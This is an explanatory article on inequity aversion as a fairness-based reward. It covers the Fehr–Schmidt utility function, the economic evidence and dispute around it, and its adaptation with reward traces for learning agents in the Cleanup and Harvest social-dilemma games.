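# Inequity aversion and fairness-based rewards for cooperation between learning agents

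## Social dilemmas, learning agents and the two test games

Inequity aversion is a preference for equal outcomes. Someone who has it loses utility whenever their payoff differs from other people's. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt put the idea into a formula in 1999 to explain behaviour that pure self-interest could not. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018), Hughes, Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind built the formula into the rewards of artificial agents that learn by trial and error. Groups of these agents cooperated in two simple video games, Cleanup and Harvest, where self-interested learners had failed to.

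### Social dilemmas

A social dilemma is a situation in which each individual does better by defecting, but everyone does worse if all defect than if all cooperate. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time. The payoffs below come from *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a suite of test games for learning agents. Each cell gives the payoff to the player whose choice labels the row.

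| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 1 |

Defecting gives a player 5 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of −1 if the other player defects. Defection is better by 2 either way, so two players who reason like this both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

For games with more players, Hughes and colleagues follow the sociologist Peter Kollock in separating two kinds of dilemma. In a public goods dilemma, individuals must make a sacrifice to provide something all can use, as when farmers give up days of work to maintain a shared irrigation canal. In a commons dilemma, individuals must hold back from depleting a shared resource, such as a local fishery. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) distinguishes the two by who must make the sacrifice. A few contributors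 can supply a public good that benefits everybody, whereas in a commons every agent always faces the same temptation.

### Agents that learn

A payoff table represents cooperation as a single move, but people who share a fishery cooperate by limiting their catches over a season. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) criticised decades of research on payoff tables for this, and proposed studying dilemmas in which cooperation and defection are patterns of behaviour.

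Mathematically, this is a Markov game. At any moment the game is in some state, which in Cleanup includes the position of every agent, apple and patch of waste. Each agent picks an action and receives a numerical reward. The probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and these actions. The games here are partially observable, meaning that each agent sees only part of the state.

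An agent's policy is its rule for acting: given what it sees, how likely it is to take each available action. Learning means changing the policy so as to increase the expected value of

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. The shrinkage adds up fast. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a value Guo and colleagues use in SocialJax, an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now, and one 500 steps away for less than a hundredth.

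Hughes and colleagues trained their agents with an actor-critic method called A3C. A neural network does two jobs for each agent: the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much discounted reward is still to come. The agent plays $k$ steps and then computes

$$A = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{k-1}u_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k}) - V(s_t),$$

where $u$ is the reward it learns from, $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $V$ is the critic's estimate. The first terms add up what actually happened, plus a guess about what follows; the last term is what the critic had expected. If $A$, the advantage, is positive, things went better than expected, and the update makes the actions just taken more likely. If it is negative, the update makes them less likely. To gather experience faster, 24 copies of each agent play in separate copies of the game.

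Each agent learns independently, from its own observations and rewards, and treats the others as part of the environment. This is simple and scales, but the others are learning too, so when one agent improves its policy, the environment changes for the rest. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) calls this non-stationarity. For example, cleaning a river might bring an agent reward early in training but stop doing so once a neighbour has learned to take the apples.

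The reward $u$ in the formula is the sum of extrinsic reward, which comes from the game, and intrinsic reward, which the designer adds. The agent learns from the sum and cannot tell the two parts apart, so a designer can change what it learns to do without changing the game's rules. Inequity aversion is an intrinsic reward that penalizes an agent for receiving less or more than others. When researchers score the group, they count only extrinsic reward.

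### Cleanup and Harvest

Both games take place on a two-dimensional grid with five agents. Each agent sees a window of 15 by 15 cells around itself and has 8 to 10 actions for moving, turning and firing one or two kinds of beam. An agent gets a reward of 1 for eating an apple.

Cleanup is the public goods game. Apples grow in a field, and a separate river (the 2018 paper also calls it an aquifer) supplies the field with water. At each step, waste appears in the river with probability 0.5 until it covers 40 per cent of the river. The river then counts as saturated, and no apples grow. Each episode starts with the river saturated, so no agent earns any reward until one of them cleans. Agents clean with a beam and get no reward for doing so. The beam has a short range, as *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) points out, so a cleaner has to leave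 the apples to the others.

The published growth rule almost certainly contains an error. The appendix to the 2018 paper gives the probability of a new apple as $0.125x$, where $x$ is the saturation of the river, which would make apples most plentiful when the river is dirtiest. But in the main text, waste lowers the growth rate linearly to zero, and according to the appendix's next sentence, agents cannot earn anything until they clean. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019), which shares authors with the 2018 paper, and *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2021) also describe growth falling as waste rises. The natural correction is $0.125(1-x)$, with $x$ running from 0 for a clean river to 1 at saturation. This cannot be checked against the original code, which was never open source according to Ecosyste.ms' *Sequential Social Dilemma Games*, a page about a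 public re-implementation.

Harvest is the commons game, and it has no river. The chance that an apple regrows depends on how many other apples lie within two steps, counting horizontal and vertical moves. The average waits below are calculated from these probabilities, assuming the neighbouring apples stay where they are.

| Apples within two steps | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
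| 0 | 0 | never |
| 1 | 0.005 | 200 steps |
| 2 | 0.02 | 50 steps |
| 3 or more | 0.05 | 20 steps |

An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Picking one apple from a dense patch barely reduces the group's future harvest. Thinning a patch until each empty cell has only one neighbouring apple makes regrowth ten times slower, and once the last apple is taken, nothing regrows there for the rest of the episode. Some apples also link one patch to the next, so to harvest sustainably, agents have to leave those apples and pick where apples are dense.

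In both games agents can punish each other with a fining beam. A hit subtracts 1 from the user's reward and 50 from the target's, while a miss has no penalty. An apple is worth 1, so a single hit cancels the combined reward from 51 apples. In the earlier commons game of Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, described in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, the beam instead removed its target from play for a while. *Gossip Agents* (2026), which still uses a time-out beam, reports that agents in earlier work learned to remove rivals and harvest with fewer competitors. The resource survived because competitors were absent, and no agent had learned restraint. A fined agent stays on the map, so fining has to work by changing what that agent learns.

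Researchers still use the games, with variations. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) keeps the 15 by 15 view and the 1-for-50 fine. SocialJax has seven agents, an 11 by 11 view and lower regrowth rates for Harvest. Returns from different papers are therefore not directly comparable, even when the games share a name.

### Reading a Schelling diagram

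A payoff table for five players would need five dimensions. The economist Thomas Schelling instead used a plot with two curves. The horizontal axis gives $x$, the number of other agents that cooperate. One curve, $C(x)$, shows what an agent earns if it cooperates too, and the other, $D(x)$, shows what it earns if it defects. At any given $x$, the higher curve shows which choice earns the agent more.

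In the diagram for the Prisoner's Dilemma above, $x$ takes only two values. At $x = 0$ the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 1, and at $x = 1$ they get 3 and 5. The defector's curve is higher at both points.

Hughes and colleagues use such curves to define a sequential social dilemma. In the notation of Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, with $N$ agents in all, the conditions are:

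- Everyone cooperating beats everyone defecting: $C(N-1) > D(0)$.
- Cooperating among cooperators beats cooperating alone: $C(N-1) > C(0)$.
- Defection pays more at one end of the diagram or at both. If $D(x) > C(x)$ when few others cooperate, the motive is fear of exploitation. If $D(x) > C(x)$ when many others cooperate, the motive is greed.

This is weaker than the everyday definition, because defection doesn't have to be the better choice at every point. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both fear and greed, but either one is enough to make a game a social dilemma.

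Hughes and colleagues had to measure the payoffs of Cleanup because nobody can write them down by hand. They trained cooperators and defectors by altering the games. In Harvest, they made cooperators by preventing some agents from gathering apples in sparse areas. In Cleanup, they made defectors by removing some agents' ability to clean, and gave the others a small share in the group's reward to encourage cleaning. They then ran groups that mixed cooperators and defectors and plotted the average payoffs, which met the conditions for a social dilemma in both games.

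The paper's claim that the diagrams "prove" the games to be dilemmas is a bit strong, because a Schelling diagram describes a game together with a particular choice of cooperators and defectors, and other choices give other curves. In SocialJax, Guo and colleagues took their cooperators from agents trained on a shared reward and their defectors from agents trained on their own. Cleanup showed greed, and apples needed at least three cleaners to grow. The open-field version of Harvest showed fear, because one defector did severe damage by eating the last apple in a patch, yet an agent among cooperators did best by cooperating. In OpenSocialJax, the players were copies of a language model, GPT-6-Luna, instructed to care either about the group or only about their own score. In these variants, which had extra hidden rules, a player scored more by defecting at every point in Harvest, while Cleanup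 again showed greed without fear. If nobody else cleans in Cleanup, there are no apples to lose, so a lone cleaner has little to fear from being exploited. All three studies support the conclusion that each game contains a real temptation to defect.

### Measuring how a group does

A single agent has one score. A group can be rich and unequal, or equal and starving, so Hughes and colleagues report several measures.

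Collective return is the extrinsic reward earned by the whole group in an episode. The 2018 paper's appendix describes it as both a total and an average over players, but gives a formula that divides the total by the episode length. With five agents and a fixed episode length, the choice of definition changes the units but does not change the ranking of methods. Fines reduce collective return, so the paper also plots the number of apples eaten in Harvest.

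Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of income inequality. If $R^i$ is agent $i$'s total extrinsic reward over the episode,

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R^i - R^j|}{2N\sum_i R^i}.$$

The numerator adds up the gaps in return between every pair of agents, and the denominator scales that sum by the group's total return. $E$ is 1 when all returns are equal and 0.2 when one agent out of five gets all the reward. $E$ is designed for returns of zero or more, but a fine of 50 can easily push an agent's return below zero. $E$ can then turn negative and is hard to interpret.

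Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect positive rewards. A group that eats steadily through 1,000 steps scores about 500, and one that strips the orchard in the first 100 steps scores below 100. The measure captures only timing, so it has to be read alongside the number of apples collected. Cleanup also has a direct count of the waste cells each group removes.

### Why self-interested learners fail

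Eating the last apple in a patch, or staying in the field while others clean, rewards the defector within a few steps. The loss comes much later and is shared by all five agents, so the defector bears only part of it. That part is discounted because of the delay and mixed up with the effects of everything else that happened in between. Agents learning by trial and error therefore easily connect defection with the reward, but hardly connect it with the loss at all.

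In SocialJax, agents trained on their own rewards averaged a return of 0 in Cleanup and 67 in the open-field Harvest, while the same algorithm with a shared reward reached 970 and 420. Much more capable systems also struggle. OpenSocialJax put eight language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol, through repeated trials of the harder variants. For nearly every model, fewer agents did most of the cleaning as the trials went on, and every team exhausted its orchard. The test covered only three random configurations per game, but one agent's notes show that it meant to compete, advising itself to "eat the good ones before rivals do".

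With a common reward, the apparent fix given those SocialJax numbers, an agent can no longer tell whether its own actions earned the reward, and it may learn to idle while others work. In Cleanup, agents that pooled only part of their rewards reached 1,780, compared with 970 under full sharing. Hughes and colleagues had a further reason to avoid a common reward: they wanted to study how altruism emerges among separately motivated individuals, and a common reward assumes it from the start.

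## The Fehr–Schmidt utility function and its predictions for one-shot games

By the late 1990s, economists were struggling to reconcile results from laboratory experiments. People turned down money because a bargain was unequal, yet they accepted far more unequal outcomes in experimental markets. In public goods games, most people ended up contributing nothing, but when the same people could pay to punish each other, most contributed everything they had. In 1999, Fehr and Schmidt argued in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* that a single utility function could explain all these results if some people dislike inequality and others care only about money.

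### The formula

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the amounts that $n$ players take home. Player $i$'s utility is

$$U_i(x) = x_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_j - x_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(x_i - x_j, 0).$$

The first term is the player's own payoff. The second is the penalty for being behind, which adds up how much more each higher-earning player received. The third is the penalty for being ahead, which adds up how much less each lower-earning player received. Dividing by $n-1$ stops the penalties from growing merely because the group is larger.

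Suppose a player with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$ earns 10 in a group of five, and the others earn 14, 12, 10 and 6. The richer players are ahead by 4 and 2, so the penalty for being behind is $1 \times 6/4 = 1.5$. The poorer one is behind by 4, so the penalty for being ahead is $0.6 \times 4/4 = 0.6$. Utility is $10 - 1.5 - 0.6 = 7.9$. The function compares this player with each of the others but does not compare the others with one another, so the gap of 8 between the richest and the poorest of them is not penalized.

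Fehr and Schmidt restrict the weights to $\beta_i \le \alpha_i$ and $0 \le \beta_i < 1$. The first condition means that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. Loewenstein, Thompson and Bazerman found this pattern in 1989 when they asked people to rank outcomes for themselves and another person.

The limits on $\beta$ are easiest to understand with two players. Someone who is ahead and has $\beta = 0.5$ is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other player, because the gift costs 1 and closes the gap by 2. At $\beta = 1$ they would be willing to throw away a dollar to shrink their lead, which Fehr and Schmidt thought implausible. A negative $\beta$ would describe someone who enjoys being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt believed such people exist, but left them out because they hardly affect the outcomes of the games in the paper.

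The parameter $\alpha$ has no upper bound. A player who is behind will give up a dollar if this costs the richer player at least $(1+\alpha)/\alpha$ dollars, which is 2 dollars at $\alpha = 1$ and 1.25 dollars at $\alpha = 4$.

The Fehr–Schmidt utility function is for one-shot games, which people play once for a single final payoff. Agents in Cleanup and Harvest collect rewards throughout an episode, so Hughes and colleagues had to adapt the function.

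### Bargaining, giving and markets

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share $s$ of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money takes any positive offer, and a proposer who knows this offers next to nothing. Real proposers are more generous. Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from published experiments and found that 71 per cent were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum. Under 4 per cent were below 20 per cent, and responders often rejected offers that low.

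Accepting an offer $s$ below one half gives the responder a utility of $s - \alpha(1-2s)$, while rejecting gives 0. The responder therefore rejects any offer below $\alpha/(1+2\alpha)$. This threshold is a fifth of the money at $\alpha = 1/3$ and a third at $\alpha = 1$. A proposer with $\beta$ above 0.5 offers half because they dislike being ahead, while one with a lower $\beta$ offers only enough to avoid a likely rejection.

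In the dictator game, the responder cannot refuse the offer, and the formula predicts behaviour poorly. It predicts that people with $\beta$ above 0.5 give half and those with $\beta$ below 0.5 give nothing, but in a 1994 experiment by Forsythe and colleagues, about 60 per cent gave something in between. Fehr and Schmidt attributed this to their assumption that the penalty is linear. If each extra dollar of advantage adds a larger penalty than the last, a dictator may give something but stop short of half. A curved penalty therefore fixes the prediction, but it adds free parameters to fit.

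Whether inequity-averse people behave fairly or ruthlessly depends on whether any one of them can prevent an unequal outcome. In 1991 Roth and colleagues ran a market game in four countries, with nine proposers competing to have one responder accept an offer. Within five or six rounds, the responder was getting almost everything in all four. The Fehr–Schmidt function predicts this for every $\alpha$ and $\beta$. A proposer who holds out for a fairer split loses to a higher bid and the outcome is still unequal, so the proposer does better by winning.

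### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In an example Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. The formula turns these payoffs into the following utilities for the row player.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | $3$ | $0 - 5\alpha$ |
| **Defect** | $5 - 5\beta$ | $1$ |

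The penalties appear only where one player exploits the other, because the payoffs are equal everywhere else. If the other player cooperates, cooperating is a best reply (no other choice gives higher utility) when $3 \ge 5 - 5\beta$, or

$$\beta \ge \frac{5-3}{5-0} = 0.4.$$

The numerator is the temptation to defect, and the denominator is the payoff gap that defecting would create. A wider gap makes cooperation easier to sustain. With the payoffs in the earlier table, where the lone cooperator got −1 instead of 0, the threshold would be $2/6$, or about 0.33.

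If the other player defects, cooperating gives $-5\alpha$ and defecting gives 1. Defecting is therefore better for every $\alpha \ge 0$, and its advantage grows with $\alpha$. This makes mutual defection always a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by deviating alone. When both players have $\beta \ge 0.4$, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium too. Inequity aversion can thus add a second, better equilibrium to the game, but it doesn't guarantee that the players will reach it.

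Whether they do depends on trust, and this is where $\alpha$ matters. Let $p$ be the probability that the other player cooperates. For $\beta$ above 0.4, comparing the expected utilities shows that cooperating is worthwhile only if

$$p \ge \frac{1+5\alpha}{5\alpha+5\beta-1}.$$

With $\beta = 0.6$, a player with $\alpha = 0.6$ needs to be 80 per cent sure that the other player will cooperate before choosing to cooperate. This threshold rises to 86 per cent at $\alpha = 1$ and 95 per cent at $\alpha = 4$.

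Letting one player move first removes much of the problem. If the second mover has $\beta$ above 0.4, they answer cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. Even a purely selfish first mover who knows this cooperates, because mutual cooperation gives them 3 and mutual defection gives them 1. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who chose simultaneously.

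### Contributing to a public good

The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to $n$ players. Each starts with an endowment $y$ and contributes an amount $g_i$ between 0 and $y$. Every unit in the common pot pays $m$ to every player, contributors and free-riders alike, so

$$x_i = y - g_i + m\sum_{j} g_j, \qquad \frac{1}{n} < m < 1.$$

Because $m$ is below 1, contributing a unit loses the contributor $1-m$. Because $m$ is above $1/n$, the group as a whole gains.

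Suppose $k$ of the players contribute nothing and the rest all contribute the same amount. A contributor who considers withholding one unit faces three effects:

- They save $1-m$ in money.
- Each of the $k$ free-riders is now one unit less ahead of them, which is worth $\alpha k/(n-1)$.
- They move one unit ahead of the other $n-1-k$ contributors, which costs $\beta(n-1-k)/(n-1)$.

The contributor holds firm only if the cost is at least as large as the two gains together. Rearranged, the condition is

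$$\frac{k}{n-1} \le \frac{m+\beta-1}{\alpha+\beta}.$$

With no free-riders this reduces to $\beta \ge 1-m$. Someone with a lower $\beta$ never contributes, whatever the others do.

With five players, $m = 0.4$, and contributors who have $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, the right-hand side is $0.2/1.8$, or about 0.11. If everyone contributes, the left-hand side is 0 and cooperation holds, since a player who withholds a unit gains 0.6 in money but loses 0.8 in utility from moving ahead of the others. If one player free-rides, the left-hand side is $1/4$ and cooperation fails. Withholding a unit now brings a contributor 0.6 in money plus 0.25 from being less far behind the free-rider. The loss from moving ahead is only 0.6, because there are only three other contributors to move ahead of.

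The other four can't settle on a lower common level either, because the condition doesn't depend on the amount contributed. Fehr and Schmidt prove that when $k/(n-1)$ exceeds $m/2$, the only equilibrium is for nobody to contribute. Here 0.25 exceeds 0.2, so one selfish player prevents cooperation among four people who would otherwise be willing to cooperate. Even reducing $\alpha$ to 0, which the restriction $\beta \le \alpha$ forbids, would only make these contributors indifferent between giving and withholding.

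This prediction agrees reasonably well with what people do. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, with 1,042 subjects, 73 per cent contributed nothing in the final round. They used the final round because by then people understand the game and have no future rounds to protect. Selfishness would also explain most of this result, but the formula adds a reason why people who are willing to cooperate might stop.

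### When players can punish

Fehr and Gächter (1996) added a second stage to the game, in which players saw what everyone had contributed and could pay roughly 0.2 units to reduce another player's earnings by one unit. Players who only maximize money would never pay, so the second stage should not affect contributions. In the experiment, however, about 80 per cent of the subjects contributed their whole endowment in the final round.

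Fehr and Schmidt explain costly punishment by players' dislike of earning less than others, which $\alpha$ measures. A free-rider earns more than the contributors, and if a contributor pays $c$ to reduce the free-rider's payoff by one unit, the gap between them shrinks by $1-c$. A contributor with a high enough $\alpha$ finds this worth the money, so the threat to punish is credible, and a selfish player who expects punishment contributes to avoid it.

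In the five-player example, suppose the four inequity-averse players act as enforcers. Fehr and Schmidt's condition, with $n'$ enforcers, is

$$c < \frac{\alpha}{(n-1)(1+\alpha)-(n'-1)(\alpha+\beta)},$$

and each enforcer also needs $\beta \ge 1-m$. With four enforcers this gives $c < 1/2.6$, or about 0.38, so a cost of 0.2 is low enough. Let everyone start with 10 units. If all five contribute everything, each ends with 20. A lone free-rider would end with 26 if nobody punished. In the proposed equilibrium, each enforcer takes away about 2.6 units, which brings the free-rider down to the enforcers' own level of about 15.5. Free-riding no longer pays.

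So $\alpha$ has opposite effects in the two versions of the game. A strong dislike of being behind makes contributors give up as soon as somebody exploits them if they can't punish, but makes them willing to enforce cooperation if they can. Sometimes one enforcer is enough. For the fining beam in Cleanup and Harvest, $c$ is 1/50, so a single enforcer among five players would need an $\alpha$ of only about 0.09. But this calculation assumes that players foresee punishment, and agents that learn by trial and error have to discover it.

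Under the same conditions, there is an equilibrium at every contribution level where all players contribute the same amount, including zero. Fehr and Schmidt argue that people will settle on full contribution because it is both equal and best for everyone. That is plausible for people who can think about the game as a whole, but it doesn't follow from the utility function.

### How inequity-averse people are

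Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of weights that would roughly reproduce published ultimatum results, rather than estimating weights for individuals. They used rejections to set $\alpha$ and offers to set $\beta$. They assumed that 30 per cent of people have $\alpha = 0$, 30 per cent have 0.5, 30 per cent have 1 and 10 per cent have 4. For $\beta$, the shares were 30 per cent at 0, 30 per cent at 0.25 and 40 per cent at 0.6. They then checked whether this distribution was compatible with the other games. In a typical public goods game with four players and $m = 0.5$, cooperation needs all four to have $\beta$ of at least 0.5, which would be true of only 2.6 per cent of random groups.

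A better test is to measure each person's weights and check whether they predict that person's behaviour in other games. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011), in *A within-subject analysis of other-regarding preferences*, did this with four games. According to their 2010 working paper, they recruited 72 people and analysed the 61 whose answers were consistent enough to yield both weights. They calculated $\alpha$ from the lowest offer a person would accept in an ultimatum game over £20. Someone indifferent between accepting and rejecting £5 has $\alpha = 0.5$. To measure $\beta$, they had people choose between keeping £20 while the other person got nothing and an equal payment to both, which varied from £0 to £20 each. Someone indifferent between keeping the £20 and both getting £12 has $\beta = 0.4$.

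The resulting distribution of $\alpha$ was close to the one Fehr and Schmidt had assumed. The values of $\beta$ were higher than they had assumed, with 56 per cent of people at 0.5 or above. But the estimates for 23 of the 61 people violated the restriction $\beta \le \alpha$, and the two weights were uncorrelated, whereas Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that they rise together.

The predictions for other games roughly matched the group totals but were often wrong about individuals. With $m = 0.7$ in the public goods game, people with $\beta$ below 0.3 should contribute nothing. There were 20 such people, and 17 people contributed nothing, but 13 of the 20 did contribute. In the ultimatum game, the 33 people with a $\beta$ above 0.5 should have offered half. In total, 29 people offered half, but only 18 of them were among those 33.

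*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) has the largest collection of estimates. It combines 289 estimates from 40 articles, counting the more precise ones more heavily. The table compares the average weights. The means for Fehr and Schmidt follow from their assumed shares, and the ranges in the last row are 95 per cent intervals.

| | Basis | Mean $\alpha$ | Mean $\beta$ |
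|---|---|---|---|
| Fehr and Schmidt | Shares chosen to fit ultimatum games | 0.85 | 0.32 |
| Blanco and colleagues | 61 people, one session each | 1.18 | 0.47 |
| Nunnari and Pozzi | 289 estimates from 40 articles | 0.47 (0.30 to 0.64) | 0.33 (0.27 to 0.40) |

Estimates of $\alpha$ vary too much for an average to summarise them well. Eight of the people in Blanco and colleagues' sample accepted nothing below an equal split, which shows only that their $\alpha$ is at least 4.5. The paper sets it to exactly 4.5, and these eight account for about half of the mean of 1.18. In the meta-analysis, the unweighted median of $\alpha$ is 0.12, and about 40 per cent of the estimates are zero or negative. Where a study estimated both weights, being behind mattered more than being ahead in only 57 of 140 pairs, which is poor support for the restriction $\beta \le \alpha$.

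Nunnari and Pozzi also found that the weights depend on the task. Estimates of $\alpha$ were larger, and estimates of $\beta$ smaller, when people were responding to one another than when one person chose between payments. They found no compelling evidence of publication bias, and both averages stayed clearly above zero after they corrected for it.

An average $\beta$ of 0.33 is below the 0.4 needed in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, and well below the 0.6 needed in a public goods game with $m = 0.4$. If the formula is right, cooperation among people depends on a minority with unusually high weights, or on punishment. Designers of learning agents can choose any weights, regardless of these estimates.

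### The dispute among economists

The sharpest attack came from two game theorists, first in Shaked's self-described pamphlet *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (2005) and then in Binmore and Shaked's *Experimental economics* (2010), which used inequity aversion as a case study of how the field should tighten its standards. Their main complaint was that ultimatum data are compatible with many distributions of weights, so choosing one that also suits other games proves little. They also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the distribution in later papers when new data required it.

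Fehr and Schmidt (2009), in *On Inequity Aversion*, replied that they had never claimed to identify a unique distribution and had themselves called the test crude. In three later papers on contracts, they had used the same two types of people instead of four, with 60 per cent selfish and 40 per cent at $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 0.6$. They said they did this because games with several stages are very tedious to solve with four types. They also pointed out that Shaked had dropped an earlier charge of a false conclusion, which they attributed to his error and perhaps to a misprinted inequality sign.

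The change of distribution affects the prediction, however. With the original four types, Fehr and Schmidt calculated that 61 per cent of random groups could sustain cooperation in the punishment experiment. With the simplified types, the same conditions give 87 per cent. Either number could pass as roughly consistent with the 80 per cent of subjects who cooperated fully, which is what worried Binmore and Shaked.

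Eckel and Gintis (2010) also replied, arguing that many experiments support inequality aversion as a motive. In a rejoinder, Binmore and Shaked noted that neither published reply had challenged their factual claims. Their own explanation was that people bring social norms into the laboratory, and the framing of an experiment triggers one of them. Fehr and Schmidt objected that without a theory of which norm applies when, this can explain any result after the fact. That criticism is fair, but it doesn't make the model's fit across games more convincing. The dispute doesn't affect the derivations for given weights.

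A different objection, from Charness and Rabin (2002) and Engelmann and Strobel (2004), is that people often want to raise the group's total payoff or help whoever has least. These motives can conflict with the formula's aversion to inequality. Suppose someone will receive 10 in any case and must choose what two others get: either 2 and 10, or 6 and 14. The second option gives both of them 4 more, and nobody gets less. But the penalties are $4\beta$ for the first option and $2\alpha + 2\beta$ for the second, so the formula predicts that anyone with $\alpha$ greater than $\beta$ picks the first. The many estimates of $\alpha$ at or below zero suggest that plenty of people would pick the second.

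Part of the debate that followed was about whether economics students, who are often used as subjects, behave differently from other people. By 2009, Fehr and Schmidt accepted that concern for the group's welfare matters alongside inequity aversion. They defended their formula as a deliberate simplification that lets researchers solve complicated games.

The formula also ignores intentions. It uses only final payoffs, so a responder should treat a low offer the same way whoever or whatever produced it. In 1995 Blount compared offers chosen by a proposer with offers generated by a random device. Some responders rejected unequal offers in both cases, which supports a dislike of inequality as such, but the minimum offer they would accept was significantly higher when a person was responsible. Fehr and Schmidt discussed this result in the original paper and argued that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can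 stand in for a wish to punish bad intentions and reward good ones, as long as all the games being compared involve deliberate choices. This preserves the predictions, but the weights then describe how people react in a certain kind of situation and can't be carried over to another.

Rabin modelled intentions directly in 1993, but only for two players who choose simultaneously. Later work added reciprocity to the Fehr–Schmidt formula. In one version that Nunnari and Pozzi describe, a person puts more weight on someone else's payoff after a kind act and less after a hostile one. *Social Preferences* (Fehr and Charness, 2024) reviews the evidence on both reciprocity and preferences over how payoffs are distributed.

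Bolton and Ockenfels developed a rival formula at about the same time, in which people compare their payoff with the group's average rather than with each other person's payoff. The two formulas often make similar predictions, but they differ over punishment. If everyone but one free-rider contributes, each contributor earns less than the average. Under Bolton and Ockenfels's formula, a contributor could close that gap equally well by punishing the free-rider or another contributor. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, people overwhelmingly punished the free-riders.

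## Turning the utility function into a reward at every time step

The Fehr–Schmidt function compares final payoffs, but Hughes and colleagues subtract its penalties from the reward at every time step. Subtracting them only at the end of a 1,000-step episode of Cleanup or Harvest, based on each agent's total earnings, would give each agent a single number for a thousand actions, without showing which of them made the outcome unequal. Discounting would also weaken that signal, since at $\gamma = 0.99$ a penalty at step 1,000 keeps only about 1/23,000 of its weight as seen from the first step. Subtracting penalties at every step requires a way to tell who is ahead at any given moment.

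### Agents that earn at different moments

The obvious approach, putting the current step's rewards into the formula, can't distinguish equality from monopoly. Suppose two agents each eat an apple every ten steps, five steps apart. Their incomes are equal, but whichever agent eats is ahead by 1 at that step and loses $\beta$. If instead one agent eats every ten steps and the other gets nothing, the eater is still ahead by 1 whenever it eats and loses the same $\beta$ per apple.

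It also gives agents no reason to change their behavior. If we ignore fines and no two agents eat at the same step, the penalty for being ahead would make every apple worth $1-\beta$ to rich and poor agents alike. Shrinking all of an agent's rewards by the same factor doesn't change which behavior is best for it.

Hughes and colleagues therefore compare reward traces. A reward trace is a decaying running sum of an agent's past rewards:

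$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t.$$

Here $r_i^t$ is the extrinsic reward of agent $i$ at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ is a second number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. The trace starts at zero in each episode. Eating an apple adds 1 to it, and at every later step the trace is multiplied by $\gamma\lambda$. Hughes and colleagues point out that this record of recent rewards has the same form as an eligibility trace, a standard device in reinforcement learning that records how recently an agent visited a state so that later rewards can be credited to that state.

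The product $\gamma\lambda$ sets how long the memory lasts. The 2018 paper gives neither number, but two later papers that share authors with it do give values. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) compares its method with inequity-averse agents that use $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda = 0.95$. The product is 0.9405, so an apple's weight halves after about 11 steps and falls to a twentieth after about 49. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) sets the combined decay to 0.975, which gives a half-life of about 27 steps.

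With the trace, the two agents in the alternating case above are still penalized for eating at different times, but much less than an agent that eats while the other gets nothing. The following figures come from applying the formula with a decay of 0.9405 and $\beta = 0.05$, and do not appear in any of these papers. When the two agents alternate, the one that has just eaten has a trace of 2.18 and the other has 1.60. The lead of 0.58 shrinks for five steps and then passes to the other agent. Each agent loses about 0.13 in reward per apple to the penalty for being ahead. An agent that eats at the same rate while the other gets nothing loses about 0.84 per apple.

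A trace measures recent income and takes little account of accumulated wealth. After 100 steps, an apple contributes only 0.002 to it. If one agent cleans for 100 steps while another eats, and then they swap, they finish the episode with equal returns, but one of them counts as ahead for most of it. A longer memory would soften this problem but, as the arithmetic below shows, would also make the same $\beta$ much harsher. Wang and colleagues argue only for the general principle that agents should be compared on rewards averaged over time, regardless of their exact timing. They also tried a forward-looking version, which compares the rewards agents expect.

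### The full formula

The reward that agent $i$ learns from, which Hughes and colleagues call its subjective reward, is

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t, 0).$$

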